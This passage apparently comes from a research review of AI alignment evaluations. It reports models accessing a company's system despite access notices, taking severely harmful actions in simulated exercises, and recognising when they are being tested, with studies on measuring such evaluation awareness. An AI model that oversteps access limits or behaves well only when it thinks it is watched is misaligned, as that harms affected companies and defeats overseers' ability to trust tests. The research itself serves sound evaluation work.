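| **Opus 4.7** | A record showing that the company was years old | Accessed its system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
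| **Opus 4.7** | A notice that access was not permitted | Accessed it in 23% of runs, mostly only to read |
| **Opus 4.7** | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never accessed it |

For Mythos 5, the first edit changed what the model said but not what it did. Its statements may not reflect the belief that guided its actions, or it may have needed to be nearly certain of harm before it would stop. The second edit is evidence that the model was not completely indifferent. The model also evidently tended to continue what it had been doing, which may explain part of its behavior apart from any goal or belief. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

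Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach the system and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. A tester who varied only the signs that the company was real would have concluded that the model didn't care about harming real companies, when it had acted on a belief that it had permission.

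Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they would do if they thought it was real.

### How often models recognise a test

More often, evaluators worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Good behaviour in a test could then come from either a model that avoids harm or one that does so only when it thinks someone is watching.

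A model can recognize a test from the task or from flaws in the simulated surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated the two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They took ordinary coding tasks from their colleagues' real use of Claude and ran them again in a simulated environment. When models compared the simulated transcripts with real ones, the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models more easily identified tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The ordinary tasks serve as a control for the artificial surroundings, just as an image of a bird pasted onto a matching background serves as a control for the pasting.

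Counting how often a model mentions a test is a less reliable way to measure whether it believes it is being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards is also flawed, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model didn't have while acting.

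Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined internal activity in six open models. A simple readout of this activity could distinguish test questions from ordinary user messages better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of recognising a test. The readout's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. Other experiments have tested whether recognition changes behaviour by adding statements about being tested to a model's reasoning or removing them, with mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which these edits changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which they had little or no effect on the models' answers.
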